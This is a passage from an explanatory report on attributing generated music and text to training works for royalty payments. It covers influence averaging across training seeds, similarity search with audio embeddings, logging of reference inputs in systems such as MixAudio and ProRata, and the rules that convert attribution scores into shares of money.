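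Payments for one model are also easier to check. An auditor could retrain once without the forty songs, keeping all random choices fixed, and compare the result with the prediction. The contract would still have to specify what replaces those songs in the training batches, because shifting the other songs to fill the gaps would change the data order and could produce a quite different model.

The argument for using average influence across seeds is that a seed is an arbitrary number the operator picks. Unlike luck with listeners, which at least reflects somebody's response to the music, luck with the seed has nothing to do with the music. If payments depended on a single run, two songwriters whose works are equally useful on average could receive very different amounts, and could trade places when the operator trains its next version. An average would also be easier to predict when they negotiate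 a licence, before anybody knows how the run will turn out. TRAK already averages over several trained models, as Khaddaj and colleagues describe.

An average would give a work little credit for making outputs more consistent between runs, an effect that Mlodozeniec and colleagues measured separately. The larger obstacle is cost. If the scores from two runs have a correlation of r, a standard formula from test theory estimates the correlation between two averages of R runs each:

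R × r / (1 + (R − 1) × r)

Lee and colleagues found a correlation of at most 0.08 between seeds. At that level, it would take 46 runs to reach a correlation of 0.8. With a backward pass for each run, attributing a single output would take as much compute as training the model 138 to 230 times. Scores for whole catalogs might need fewer runs, but that would need to be measured.

The two approaches may lead to similar payments in the long run, because good and bad luck should roughly cancel out if an operator trains many models and the contract doesn't set negative scores to zero. The choice matters most to a songwriter with a small catalog when a single model stays on sale for years. The average seems fairer for dividing a royalty among people who have all licensed their work, because none of them controlled the seed. In a dispute about whether a particular track drew on a particular work,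 the right model to examine is the one that generated the track.

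## Matching outputs to training works by similarity

Tracing influence through a training run requires access to the model and a lot of computation. A songwriter who wants evidence without the help of the model's operator can only compare the generated track with existing songs.

### From an output to a list of candidates

Similarity-based attribution usually has four steps:

1. Convert the output and every candidate work into a form that a computer can compare, such as a fingerprint, an embedding or a string of tokens.
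2. Search for the works closest to the output.
3. Discard works whose similarity falls below a threshold.
4. Report the rest as candidates for somebody to check.

A fingerprint is a compact record of fine acoustic detail, such as the times and pitches of the loudest points in a recording. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a clip, so that similar clips get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

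cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

If a generated clip has the embedding (3, 4) and a song has (4, 3), their similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. A song with (4, −3) has a similarity of 0 to the clip. Real embeddings usually contain hundreds of numbers.

The threshold has to be strict because a large training set gives many chances for a false match. If one comparison in a million wrongly passes the threshold, a search through 5 million clips will return five false matches per output on average. Raising the threshold removes some of these false matches but also misses more real copies.

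Similarity scores have no fixed scale. *Exploring Musical Roots* (Barnett, Flores Garcia and Pardo, 2024) compared music clips using two embeddings, CLAP and CLMR. Two random clips had a median similarity of 0.51 under CLAP and 0.15 under CLMR, while very close matches scored about 0.96 and 0.88. If an operator divided $100 between a very close match and a random clip in proportion to these scores, the random clip would get about $35 under CLAP and $15 under CLMR.

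### What a match means in music

Fingerprints identify a particular recording, which is why they work for YouTube's Content ID. But generative models don't usually recreate the fine detail that fingerprints depend on, as Barnett and colleagues point out, so a generated track can copy a song without matching its fingerprint.

Finding the same composition in a new performance means ignoring changes of key, tempo and instrument. If a singer moves the melody C–E–G up a whole tone, it becomes D–F♯–A. Every note is different, but the steps between them are still four and three semitones. Version-matching models learn to ignore such changes by training on different performances of the same songs.

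General-purpose embeddings such as CLAP respond more to the overall sound. Kim and colleagues had listeners judge generated instrumental parts that a search had flagged as possible copies. Of the 32 that listeners confirmed as copies, CLAP found one, while two version-matching models found 22 and 29. At least 96% of CLAP's matches shared no melody or chord progression with the output. Comparing audio tokens directly did no better. A test that required 80% of the coarsest tokens to match, position by position, flagged four parts, and none was a real copy.

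| Representation | Same recording | Same composition, new performance | Same style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | Yes | No | No |
| Exact audio tokens | Only if almost unchanged | No | No |
| Version-matching embedding | Usually | Yes, by design | No |
| General-purpose embedding | If lightly altered | Unreliable | Partly, mainly through timbre |

The choice of embedding can therefore determine who gets paid. *ARIA* (Han, Panahi and Tatar, 2026) searched the same training set with three embeddings and checked which musical features best explained each embedding's rankings. The main pattern in the rankings from MERT, an embedding trained on a large music collection, had a correlation of 0.90 with timbre and 0.68 with harmony. For CLAP, the correlations were 0.49 and 0.36.

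CLAP also tended to give the same songs high scores whatever the output was. The absolute correlation between its scores for two different outputs averaged 0.58, so a scheme that paid by CLAP similarity would send much of the money to the same owners regardless of what customers generated. Han and colleagues conclude that this kind of search shows what the embedding is sensitive to, not how the training data influenced the generator.

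### A listening test for audio embeddings

Barnett and colleagues applied their two embeddings to VampNet, an open music generator trained on 795,000 songs. They cut songs from its training set into more than 5 million three-second clips and stored the clips' embeddings in a database that returns the closest matches within milliseconds.

To test whether the scores agree with human hearing, researchers played listeners a target clip and two others, and asked which of the two sounded more like the target. When one of the two came from the highest-scoring group, listeners chose it 97.4% of the time for CLAP and 93.2% for CLMR. High scores are a good guide to perceived resemblance, although the test used only 15 target clips.

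The researchers altered training clips and checked whether the search still found the originals. It nearly always did when they shifted the pitch by up to three semitones or changed the speed by up to 5%, but it often failed after an octave shift or a speed change of more than 10%. The search might therefore miss a generated copy of a song that was 15% faster, though most people who knew the song would recognise it.

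The researchers then generated 10,000 clips with VampNet. For 32% of them, at least one training clip had a CLMR score of 0.875 or more, a level at which listeners had found clips clearly similar. They infer that small sets of songs strongly influenced at least 30% of the outputs.

Two of their other results cast doubt on this inference. When they searched with real clips from the training set, the fifth-closest match averaged 0.872, though some of these matches may have come from the same song. The closest match to a generated clip averaged only 0.846. Scores near the threshold are therefore common between ordinary recordings. They also retrained VampNet on 30,550 songs, about 1/26 of the original number. Each song should have more influence on average in a smaller training set, but the average score of the closest match rose only to 0.850.

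### Exact matches in text

Copying is easier to detect in text, because a copied sentence contains exactly the same words. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, present a tool that searches all the training data of OLMo, a family of open language models. For the largest model, this is 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool works in five steps:

1. Find every passage of the model's response that occurs word for word in the training data and isn't part of a longer match.
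2. Keep the most distinctive passages, about one for every 20 tokens of the response.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents that contain each passage.
4. Merge overlapping passages, and merge excerpts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, a standard formula for keyword search. It adds up a weight for each word that two texts share, with more weight for rare words and an adjustment for document length.

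The tool measures how distinctive a passage is by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens in the training data, with a lower product meaning a more distinctive passage. Three tokens that each make up 1% of the data give one in a million. Two tokens that each make up one in 100,000 give one in 10 billion, so the shorter passage counts as more distinctive.

The search takes only about 4.5 seconds for an average response because the tool sorts the training data in advance, like a dictionary, with one entry for the text that starts at each token. The longest match for any part of the response is always next to the place where that part would appear in the sorted list. Finding that place among 4.6 trillion entries takes about 42 comparisons.

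A match proves that the words are in the training data, but the model may have learned them from another document or put them together itself. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents OLMoTrace retrieves as causes of the response. If more than ten documents contain a passage, OLMoTrace picks ten at random. This is fine for checking a fact, but a royalty based on the results would depend on which ten were picked.

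Exact matching also fails when somebody changes a few words. In tests on computer code, *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming variables broke long matches into short ones that many documents shared. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than another method on a 100-point measure of how highly each ranked the true source.

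### Why finding a fact is different from measuring influence

When a model states a fact in its own words, the search has to find texts that state the same fact. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared search methods with gradient-based attribution on a test of this called FTRACE. They trained language models on 6,708 short texts. For each of 285 facts, they then checked how many of the supporting texts appeared in a method's top 50. For Pythia-1b, an open model with a billion parameters, the search method BM25 found 78% of the supporting texts and the gradient-based method EK-FAC found 13%. Sindlinger and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which BM25 also beat gradient-based methods at finding facts.

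As Park and colleagues explain, FTRACE counts a text as correct if it expresses the same fact. It doesn't measure influence, so this result doesn't show that keyword search is better at measuring influence. Suppose ten texts state a fact, but the model learned it from only three of them. A method would still have to find all ten to get a perfect score. It would get no credit for finding another text that helped the model by teaching it how to complete sentences of that kind.

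FTRACE also favours keyword search because the questions and the supporting texts often share wording. Jiao and colleagues designed a second test to reduce this advantage. They chose 20 answers, such as names of companies and countries, and consistently replaced each with a wrong one in half of its training examples. One altered text said that caciocavallo cheese came from Canada instead of Italy. A model trained on such texts might then say that Pietro Ferrero died in Canada, which shares little wording with the sentence about cheese. On this test, BM25 found 31% of the relevant texts and EK-FAC found 47%.

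They also measured influence more directly by retraining the model without each method's top ten texts. If those texts had taught the model its answers, the retrained model should give those answers less often. The table shows the results for Pythia-1b. LESS is another gradient-based method, and Rep-Sim compares the model's internal representations of two texts.

| Method | Texts found, FTRACE | Correct answers left after removal | Texts found, altered facts | Altered answers left after removal |
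|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 78% | 49% | 31% | 18% |
| Rep-Sim | 12% | 57% | 38% | 13% |
| LESS | 17% | 37% | 50% | 12% |
| EK-FAC | 13% | not tested | 47% | 16% |

On FTRACE, LESS found less than a quarter as many of the "correct" texts as BM25, but removing the texts it selected eliminated more of the model's knowledge than removing those BM25 selected. The results for altered facts are less clear, since Rep-Sim did better than EK-FAC. The researchers questioned each retrained model five times but don't report retraining with other seeds, so chance could explain the smaller differences.

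In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained nine language models on 3,537 made-up encyclopaedia articles and several rewritten versions of each. Using made-up articles made the true source of an answer easier to establish. They then asked questions about the articles and checked whether an attribution method's top ten results included the right article or a version with the same facts. Some of the rewritten versions were "anti-documents", which keep an article's topic, name and style but remove or change the facts needed to answer the questions. A method that relies on resemblance should often pick these by mistake.

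The best of eleven text-search methods succeeded 37.3% of the time on average. The researchers then trained a ranking model on responses with known sources, using anti-documents as examples of wrong answers, and it succeeded 52.2% of the time. It succeeded on 77.2% of plain questions but only 17.7% of indirect ones. It can also use the language model's internal representations, which outsiders usually can't see in a commercial model.

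Because the source is known, this is a much better test of whether a document supports an answer, but it doesn't measure what each document contributed. An anti-document might have helped by teaching the model an invented name, but the test always counts it as wrong. Li and colleagues caution that a high rank does not definitively show that a document caused the output.

### Training an embedding to imitate influence rankings

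Similarity search would be more useful for royalties if the embedding reflected how much each training work influenced the output. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues trained such an embedding for an image generator in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025). They started with an improved version of the unlearning method that Choi and colleagues adapted for music. This version takes over two hours to attribute one generated image when there are about 100,000 training images.

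They generated 5,000 images, selected the 10,000 most similar training images for each, and used the slow method to rank those training images by influence. They then trained a small network to adjust standard embeddings of the images and their captions so that cosine similarity predicted the influence ranking. Attributing an image with the new embeddings takes about 19 milliseconds.

To test the results, they removed each method's top-ranked images, retrained the generator from scratch and measured how much its loss on the generated image increased. The table shows averages over 110 generated images, in thousandths:

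| Method | Time per image | 500 removed | 4,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | 3.51 | 3.47 |
| Standard embeddings | 19 milliseconds | 4.88 | 8.02 |
| Trained embeddings | 19 milliseconds | 5.28 | 9.35 |
| D-TRAK | 47 seconds | 5.44 | 9.59 |
| Slow unlearning method | 2.3 hours | 5.83 | 10.70 |

Even the standard embeddings did much better than random choice, so resemblance contains some information about influence. The songs that Deng and colleagues found most influential also tended to resemble the output. Training the embeddings closed roughly half the gap between the standard ones and the slow method. Retraining Stable Diffusion, a much larger image generator, would have taken too much computation, so for that model Wang and colleagues could only check how well the embeddings reproduced the slow method's rankings.

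The new embeddings capture the order of the scores but not their size, and a proportional payout would have to be based on size. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may lose information about the degree of influence, including whether it is concentrated in a few images or spread over many.

They also acknowledge that the embeddings inherit the slow method's errors. These errors could be serious, because Serrà and colleagues found that the older version of this method was barely better than chance at finding influential images.

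### Which payments similarity can support

Similarity can support a payment for a recognisable copy. If a generated track contains a melody from the songwriter's catalog, a version-matching search can find it and a person can confirm it by ear. Neither step requires access to the model. GEMA also used recognisable outputs as evidence in its case against Suno. To show that the copy came from training, the songwriter would also need evidence that the song was in the training set. A long, distinctive match is strong circumstantial evidence of this, but a common chord progression is not.

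The parties could also agree to pay for resemblance itself, for example with a fee for tracks in a particular artist's style. The similarity score would then measure what the contract pays for, even if training didn't cause the resemblance. The contract would have to specify the embedding and the score that triggers payment, and include terms for pastiche written to attract royalties.

Similarity can't establish what percentage of a track's royalty a songwriter has earned through influence. Suppose two generators produce the same track, but only one trained on the songwriter's forty songs. A similarity search gives the songs the same scores in both cases, because it compares them only with the track. To calculate a percentage, an outsider would also need scores for all the other works in the training set, which the operator might not disclose.

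A low similarity score doesn't prove that a song contributed nothing, either, since Deng and colleagues found influential songs that sounded unlike the output. An operator with access to the model can still save money by using similarity to choose candidates for a more accurate method, as Wang and colleagues did with their 10,000 images. It should also run that method on a random sample of the remaining works, to estimate how much influence the similarity search missed.

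## Recording which works are used at generation

A similarity search can show that a generated track resembles a song, but not that the generator used it. An operator could avoid this problem by building a generator that works from songs the user selects, and logging each selection.

### Separate payments for training and generation

Sony AI, which also developed the unlearning method for music, has proposed a design of this kind in *Attribution-by-Design* (Morreale, Hutiri and colleagues, 2025). The paper distinguishes between the training set, which is the music the model learns from, and the inference set, which is a library of music that users choose from when they generate a track. A song can be in either set or both.

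The owner of a song in the inference set earns a royalty whenever a user chooses it as a reference. The owner of a song in the training set would receive a separate payment for its contribution to the model. Morreale and colleagues consider that contribution impossible to measure reliably at present, so they leave this payment open and concentrate on the royalty for references. Generating a track takes four steps:

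1. The user chooses one or more reference songs. A reference can apply to the whole track or to one aspect of it, such as the guitar sound. A user who can't name a song can describe the music in words, and a search then suggests songs to choose from.
2. The system checks whether the rights holders have agreed to this use. They can allow some uses and not others, such as private use but not commercial release, and can withdraw their consent later.
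3. An encoder turns the reference songs into audio tokens, and the generator produces a new track from them.
4. The system logs the references and pays their owners, with higher rates for commercial use.

The search in the first step relies on similarity scores, but the user makes the final choice, so a bad score leads to a poor suggestion rather than a wrong payment. The scores still affect who earns money, because users can only choose songs they find.

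The log establishes that the system received a song, but not how much the song shaped the track, although Morreale and colleagues describe the link between a track and its references as certain. If a user chooses two songs, the log provides no basis for dividing $100 in royalties 60/40 instead of 50/50. If a user chooses references for the guitar and the voice but not for the melody, the generator can produce a melody from what it learned in training, and the log then lists no source for it. The system could instead pick another reference song for the melody.

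### Swapping one input at a time

Kim and colleagues tested whether logged inputs shape the output. Their generator, MixAudio, takes no text and produces stems, which are the separate instrument parts of a track. For each new stem, the user supplies an audio prompt, which in the tests was an excerpt of one or two seconds. The user can also add a context, a mix of existing stems that the new one has to fit. The prompt should determine the timbre and playing style, and the context should determine the harmony and tempo.

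For payment, MixAudio's log records a credit to the owner of the recording for the prompt and to the owner of the composition for the context. Kim and colleagues base this rule on how the model behaves, not on copyright law. If the finished track includes the context itself, the log also records a credit to the owner of that recording.

The main test replaced one input with one from another track, kept the other input the same, and generated the stem again. It compared the timbre of two clips by their average frequency content, and their harmony by how strongly each of the 12 notes of the octave sounds in each bar.

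| Input replaced | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Timbre similarity to new prompt | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Prompt | Timbre similarity to old prompt | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Prompt | Harmony correlation with the same context | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Context | Harmony correlation with new context | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Context | Harmony correlation with old context | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Context | Timbre similarity to the same prompt | 0.92 | 0.89 |

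Unrelated clips have a timbre similarity of 0.66, so after the swap the new stem was no closer in timbre to the old prompt than to an unrelated recording. The harmony correlation of 0.21 is close to the 0.20 that real stems had with the rest of their own track.

ACE-Step, an open generator that accepts the same kinds of input, also followed the prompt's timbre, but its harmony correlation with the context never rose above 0.10, and a swap hardly changed it. When the researchers shifted the context up or down by two semitones, MixAudio's stems followed in 76% of cases, where perfect following would give 86% and no following 14%. ACE-Step's stems followed in 33%, not far above the 22% expected if it ignored the shift. Credit based on a log of the contexts supplied to ACE-Step would therefore go to composers whose music had little effect on the output. An operator can't assume that logged works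 influenced the output without running tests like these on its own generator.

A swap takes only another run of the generator, so an operator could repeat it for a single disputed track. The published figures are averages, so they don't show that every prompt shaped its stem. They also can't be used as payment shares, since a similarity of 0.89 doesn't mean the prompt deserves 89% of the money. The swaps didn't test playing style, but in a separate comparison, stems resembled their own prompts in style much more than they resembled prompts from other tracks.

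### Copies that the log misses

A generator may reproduce a training song that nobody supplied as an input, in which case the log will list the wrong owners. Kim and colleagues searched for such cases among 994 generated stems. They generated half of the stems using inputs from tracks the model had not been trained on. For the other half, they used the exact inputs the model had received with a track during training, because these seemed most likely to make the model reproduce memorised music.

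Four search methods, including the team's own version-matching model, musicDNA, compared each generated stem with the training set. Together they flagged 171 stems, and three listeners judged each one without knowing which method had flagged it.

The listeners confirmed 32 reproductions. In 31 of these, the training set contained a second copy of the recording that the prompt came from, usually because a producer had delivered the same music twice. Both copies had the same owner, so the right person was already in the log. The remaining stem, from the half with training inputs, reproduced a recording whose owner was not in the log. The model reproduced it again with all eight new seeds the researchers tried, but never in eight attempts without the context.

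Finding only one uncredited copy in 994 stems is encouraging, but there may be more, because the listeners heard only flagged stems and the search left out bass and drums. Even if the search missed nothing, finding no uncredited copies among the 497 stems with unseen inputs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. At that rate, a service that generated 100,000 stems a day would produce 600 uncredited copies daily. MixAudio also doesn't generate vocals, and Kim and colleagues expect more copied compositions from generators that do, because lyrics can prompt a model to reproduce a specific song. GEMA used lyrics this way in its case against Suno.

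An operator that keeps a log therefore still needs a similarity search and people to check its results. musicDNA performed best of the four methods, but 30 of the 59 stems it flagged were not copies.

The three listeners were among the paper's authors, most of whom work at Neutune, the company behind MixAudio. The listeners placed 84% of the matches in the same category, so their judgments were fairly consistent. But somebody without a stake in the product should repeat the test before anyone bases a contract on it.

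### Crediting the documents behind an answer

Chatbots can also work from sources supplied at generation. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches a collection for documents relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's input, which the model uses to write an answer. The system can record which documents it retrieved, just as MixAudio can record its prompts. A link to the source may not be enough for publishers, because readers who already have an answer have less reason to visit the original page. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) reports that news publishers regard retrieval-augmented generation as a kind of unauthorised republishing.

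ProRata, a company founded by the search-advertising pioneer Bill Gross, pays publishers for answers of this kind. ProRata says it breaks an answer into separate factual claims, looks for each claim in the sources used to generate the answer, and calculates what proportion of the claims each source supports. According to Gelfand's *How Bill Gross is Ensuring Creators Get Their Fair Share*, half of the company's advertising and subscription revenue goes to publishers, who divide it each month in proportion to their contributions.

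Suppose an advertiser pays $5 for a click beside an answer, and $2.50 of that is set aside for publishers. The answer contains ten claims. Five appear only in article A, three only in article B, and two in neither. A's share is 50% and B's is 30%, so they get $1.25 and $0.75, and $0.50 is left over. If the company rescaled the shares to add up to 100%, A would get $1.56 and B $0.94. ProRata records unsupported claims as unsupported and leaves payment terms to its contracts, so the published method doesn't specify whether the shares are rescaled.

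It also doesn't specify how to divide credit for a claim that appears in both articles. CJR's *A Cash Infusion from Chatbots?* (2025) reports that the calculation takes into account which source reported the information first, but doesn't say how much weight this carries. Crediting the first source favours originals over imitations, which causal measures can't do. But publishers would need to know the weight, because it could move a lot of money from outlets that summarise the news to those that break it.

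In Gross's example of a monthly statement, a publisher's content appears in the answers to 7,422 of 42,150,000 queries and makes up 23% of each of those answers on average. That is equivalent to about 1,707 whole answers, or 0.004% of the total. If the publishers' half of the revenue were $1 million and every query counted equally, this publisher would get about $40.

Counting claims is still a way of matching text. The model may have learned a fact in training and would have stated it without the article, or an article may have determined the structure of an answer while supplying few of its facts. Removing the article from the input and generating the answer again is a more direct test. *MaxShapley* (2025) proposes dividing credit among retrieved sources by their Shapley values. An exact calculation for five documents requires only 32 combinations and no retraining.

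Google is testing payments that also depend on a page's role in generating the answer. Rijo (2026) explains in *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000* that a page earns money only if it contributes significantly while the model is writing. A page earns nothing if it merely confirms a fact or if the system links to it afterwards. The distinction is sensible, but some recipients don't know how Google calculates their payments. Publishers can use a log to check a payment only if they can see the log and know how it determines the amount.

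### Paying for the base training

The main objection to all these designs is that the log omits the works from which the model learned to play or write. The omission can be large. In MixAudio's tests, prompts lasted one or two seconds, while the generated sections could last up to 40 seconds. Whatever the prompt and context didn't supply had to come from training. If no user ever chose one of the songwriter's forty songs as a reference, the songwriter would earn nothing from the log, even if the model had learned from those songs a style that thousands of customers used.

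The objection also applies to the models that support the generator. Morreale and colleagues point out that the audio encoder and the model that matches text to music were also trained on human work, and argue that the people who made that work should receive some compensation.

One reply is to pay for both training and generation. Gross told Gelfand that creators should get a one-time fee when a system trains on their work and a royalty each time the work contributes to an answer. Morreale and colleagues suggest paying for training either at a flat rate or in shares based on existing influence estimates. They think the shares might be fairer, even though the estimates are uncertain. Using the estimates would bring back the problems of accuracy and cost, but errors would affect only the part of the royalty reserved for training.

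Neutune licenses its music for both training and use in the service. Rights holders have therefore agreed to both uses, but somebody still has to decide how much each is worth. Suppose an operator assigns $30 of a track's $100 in royalties to the training set and $70 to the references. If the training set contains 10,000 songs and each gets the same amount, the songwriter's forty songs earn 12 cents from the track. If one of the forty is also one of the track's two references, and the references share equally, it earns another $35. That $35 would fall to $15 if the operator changed the division from 30/70 to 70/30, and nobody can tell from the log which division is right.

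A more ambitious reply is to build what Morreale and colleagues want, a generator that relies as much as possible on its references and as little as possible on its training. The less training influences the output, the less the log leaves out. The swap tests don't show how close MixAudio comes to this, because the training set stayed the same. To find out, an operator would have to retrain the generator without some of its catalogs, supply the same prompts and contexts, and measure how much the stems change.

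Logging inputs also requires a generator that takes reference songs as input. Most people currently generate music by typing a description, and a service that works only from text has no reference song to log. Kim and colleagues suggest using the description to find a licensed recording, which then serves as the prompt. In their listening test, 17 music students rated the sound quality of MixAudio's stems 2.80 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.28 for ACE-Step's and 3.68 for real stems. The researchers didn't compare MixAudio with generators that work from text, so it's unclear whether customers would have to accept worse music to get clearer records.

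## Turning scores into payments

Every method of measuring influence produces scores for each track, and someone has to choose a rule for converting them into shares of the money. The scores aren't percentages. Some are negative, and their scale is usually arbitrary. Sellers sometimes present the conversion as automatic. Global News quotes Musical AI as saying that its technology can determine which training materials influenced an output, "down to precise percentage breakdowns".

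### Six ways to divide $100

Suppose a track earned $100 in royalties, and catalogs W, X, Y and Z have scores of 6, 3, 1 and −2. The operator could divide the money in any of these ways:

| Rule | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide each score by the total | $75.00 | $37.50 | $12.50 | −$25.00 |
| Set negative scores to zero first | $60.00 | $30.00 | $10.00 | $0 |
| Ignore minus signs | $50.00 | $25.00 | $8.33 | $16.67 |
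| Subtract the lowest score from all scores | $50.00 | $31.25 | $18.75 | $0 |
| Subtract the average, then set negatives to zero | $80.00 | $20.00 | $0 | $0 |
| Pay only the top two | $66.67 | $33.33 | $0 | $0 |

All six rules use the same scores, but W's owner gets from $50 to $80 depending on the rule, and Z's owner could receive $17 or owe $25. Subtracting the lowest score makes every payment depend on the lowest-scoring catalog. If Z's score fell to −10, W's payment would drop from $50 to $40. Subtracting the average keeps the catalogs in order, but a positive score then only means "above average", so Y earns nothing despite making a real contribution.

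*Absolute Shapley Value* (Liu, 2020) argues for ignoring the minus signs on negative effects, because a large effect in either direction matters to the model. Liu calculated Shapley values for the Iris dataset, which contains measurements of 150 flowers, then trained simple classifiers separately on the 35 flowers with the highest values and the 35 with the lowest. If the values reflect importance, the lowest-valued flowers should produce a worse classifier. With ordinary Shapley values, one type of classifier reached 100% accuracy whichever set it was trained on. When Liu ignored minus signs, its accuracy after training on the lowest-valued set was only 60%. Setting negative effects to zero worked almost as well, with 63%.

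Taking absolute values may be a good way to find data that matters, but it's an odd basis for payment, since Z's owner would earn $17 for making the track less likely. It also doubles the amount paid for noise, compared with setting negative scores to zero. A catalog with no real effect whose scores alternate between +2 and −2 would average 2 instead of 1.

Payments also depend on whether the operator divides each track's money separately or adds up the scores across tracks first. Suppose two tracks earn $100 each. Catalog A scores 60 on the first and 1 on the second, and catalog B scores 20 and 3. Dividing each track's money separately gives each catalog $100. Adding up the scores first gives A 61 of the 84 points, or about $145, and leaves B with about $55, because the scores on the first track are larger. Han and colleagues note that raw scores often differ in scale between outputs. A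 track with larger scores hasn't necessarily earned more money.

Cut-offs decide how many people get paid. Deng and colleagues simulated payments to 28,000 pop songs for 500 generated pieces. The table shows how much of the money went to the top 10% of songs:

| Songs paid per piece | Equal split | In proportion to scores | By rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 70% | 75% | 88% |
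| 100 | 28% | 32% | 56% |
| 500 | 20% | 22% | 46% |

The inequality in the first row comes largely from the size of the simulation. With one winner per piece, at most 500 of the 28,000 songs can earn anything. Even if every piece had a different winner, the top 1% of songs would still get 56% of the money, compared with the 59.6% they got in the simulation. A service with millions of outputs would probably spread the money more widely under the same rule.

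In the last row, paying in proportion to scores spreads income almost as evenly as an equal split. The scores within each top 500 are therefore probably similar, so a song's income depends mostly on how often it makes the list. A small scoring error can then determine whether a song in 501st place earns nothing or about as much as the songs just above it.

### Works that score high on every output

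Some training works get high scores whatever the customer generates, so a scheme that uses the scores directly would pay the owners of those works for almost every track. Han and colleagues call this effect global influence and propose a way to separate it from the rest of a score.

They first standardise the scores for each output, by subtracting the average over all training works and dividing by the standard deviation. They then split each standardised score into three parts:

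score = global level + group level + specific level

The global level is the work's average score over all outputs. The group level comes from subtracting the global level, sorting the outputs into clusters with similar patterns of scores, and averaging what remains of the work's score over each cluster. The specific level is whatever is left for the individual output.

Here is a small example with three works and two outputs, which is too few for a group level:

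| | Work 1 | Work 2 | Work 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for output 1 | 1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |
| Score for output 2 | 1.22 | −1.22 | 0 |
| Global level | 1.22 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Specific level, output 1 | 0 | 0.61 | −0.61 |
| Specific level, output 2 | 0 | −0.61 | 0.61 |

If the operator sets negative scores to zero and pays in proportion to the resulting scores, work 1 gets all the money for both outputs. But work 1's score is entirely global. Output 1 depends more than usual on work 2, and output 2 depends more than usual on work 3. Payments based only on the specific level would give work 2 all the money for output 1, work 3 all the money for output 2, and work 1 nothing.

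Han and colleagues measure the size of each level by its share of the sum of squared scores. In the example, the global share is 75%, so an operator could put 75% of the royalties into a general payment for training and pay out the other 25% track by track. If each output earned $100, work 1 would get $150, and works 2 and 3 would get $25 each. This seems fairer than either extreme, but the parties would still have to negotiate the split, because the 75% describes how the scores vary and doesn't measure what each kind of influence is worth.

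To measure the global level in practice, Han and colleagues fine-tuned four music generators, two sizes each of MusicGen and InspireMusic, on 30,000 ten-second segments from 10,000 tracks. They generated 480 outputs with each model and scored every segment with six attribution methods and three variants. The table shows the global share for some of these methods. The share expected by chance is about 0.2%.

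| Method | MusicGen, small | MusicGen, large | InspireMusic, small | InspireMusic, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 14% | 14% | 45% | 65% |
| Plain dot product | 11% | 13% | 36% | 40% |
| Dot product, gradients scaled to equal length | 11% | 13% | 36% | 40% |
| LoGra | 6% | 7% | 13% | 13% |
| TRAK, more damping (λ = 1) | 3% | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| TRAK, less damping (λ = 0.01) | 2% | 1% | 2% | 2% |

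The works with high global scores had gradients that pointed in a direction most outputs shared. Earlier studies attributed global influence to unusually large gradients, but the usual remedy of scaling all gradients to the same length made almost no difference here, so an operator can't count on it. Methods that account for curvature had much smaller global shares.

A high global score could still reflect a real contribution, because if the model learned something from a work that it uses in every track, that work would deserve credit for every track. To test this, Han and colleagues removed the 3,000 segments with the highest global scores, fine-tuned the model again, and compared it with a model fine-tuned without 3,000 random segments. They did this for all four generators, with scores from the plain dot product and from TRAK. In every case, removing the high-scoring segments made the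 outputs less likely on average than removing random ones.

For the small MusicGen model, the extra drop in log-likelihood was 0.0018 per token with the dot product and 0.0034 with TRAK, or about 4 and 7 over a ten-second clip of 2,000 tokens. So TRAK picked out segments with a larger overall effect, even though its global share was less than a third of the dot product's. A large global share is therefore poor evidence of a large contribution, and some of what the simpler methods measure as global influence may be error.

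The other two levels passed similar tests. For example, removing the segments with the highest specific scores for one prompt reduced the likelihood of that prompt's outputs more than that of other outputs in the same cluster. All three levels contain real information, but each test removed 10% of the training data at once, so the results can't show whether any single work's score is right.

The group and specific levels are also hard to explain to a payee. The clusters didn't correspond to genres. Two outputs from the same cluster shared a genre between 9% and 20% of the time, depending on the model and method, compared with 8% by chance. When Han and colleagues grouped the outputs by genre instead, between 20% and 57% of the 50 works with the highest specific scores changed, so a songwriter could lose a payment because the operator grouped the outputs differently.

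### Adding songs up into catalogs

Operators pay catalog owners, so they need a score for each catalog. Most methods score songs or short segments, and the simplest solution is to add up those scores. The total can hide differences between songs. Suppose one catalog has two songs that score +5 and −5 on a track, and another has two songs that score 0. Both catalogs total 0. But if the operator sets each song's negative score to zero before adding, the first catalog's total becomes 5.

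*Groups Don't Move as One* measures how much the scores within a group vary. In tests on three small classifiers, a group's total score tended to be less accurate when its individual scores varied more. Splitting each group into clusters and weighting each cluster's total separately improved predictions. These tests didn't involve retraining, but an operator could still report the variation within each catalog as a warning that its total may be unreliable.

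Totals can also be consistently too high or too low. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) compared the predicted and actual effects of removing groups of training items. The rank correlation was between 0.8 and 1.0, far higher than in recent tests on generative models, but the predictions tended to be too small. This distorts payments if the shortfall differs between catalogs. Suppose two catalogs each have a true effect of 10, and the method predicts 9 for the first and 5 for the second. If $100 is divided in proportion to the predictions, the owners receive $64 and $36 instead of $50 each.

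Catalogs by a single artist may be especially prone to such errors because their songs resemble one another. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) tests groups of very similar items because earlier work found that group estimates fail on them. Its method adds a term for the interactions between items that a simple sum leaves out.

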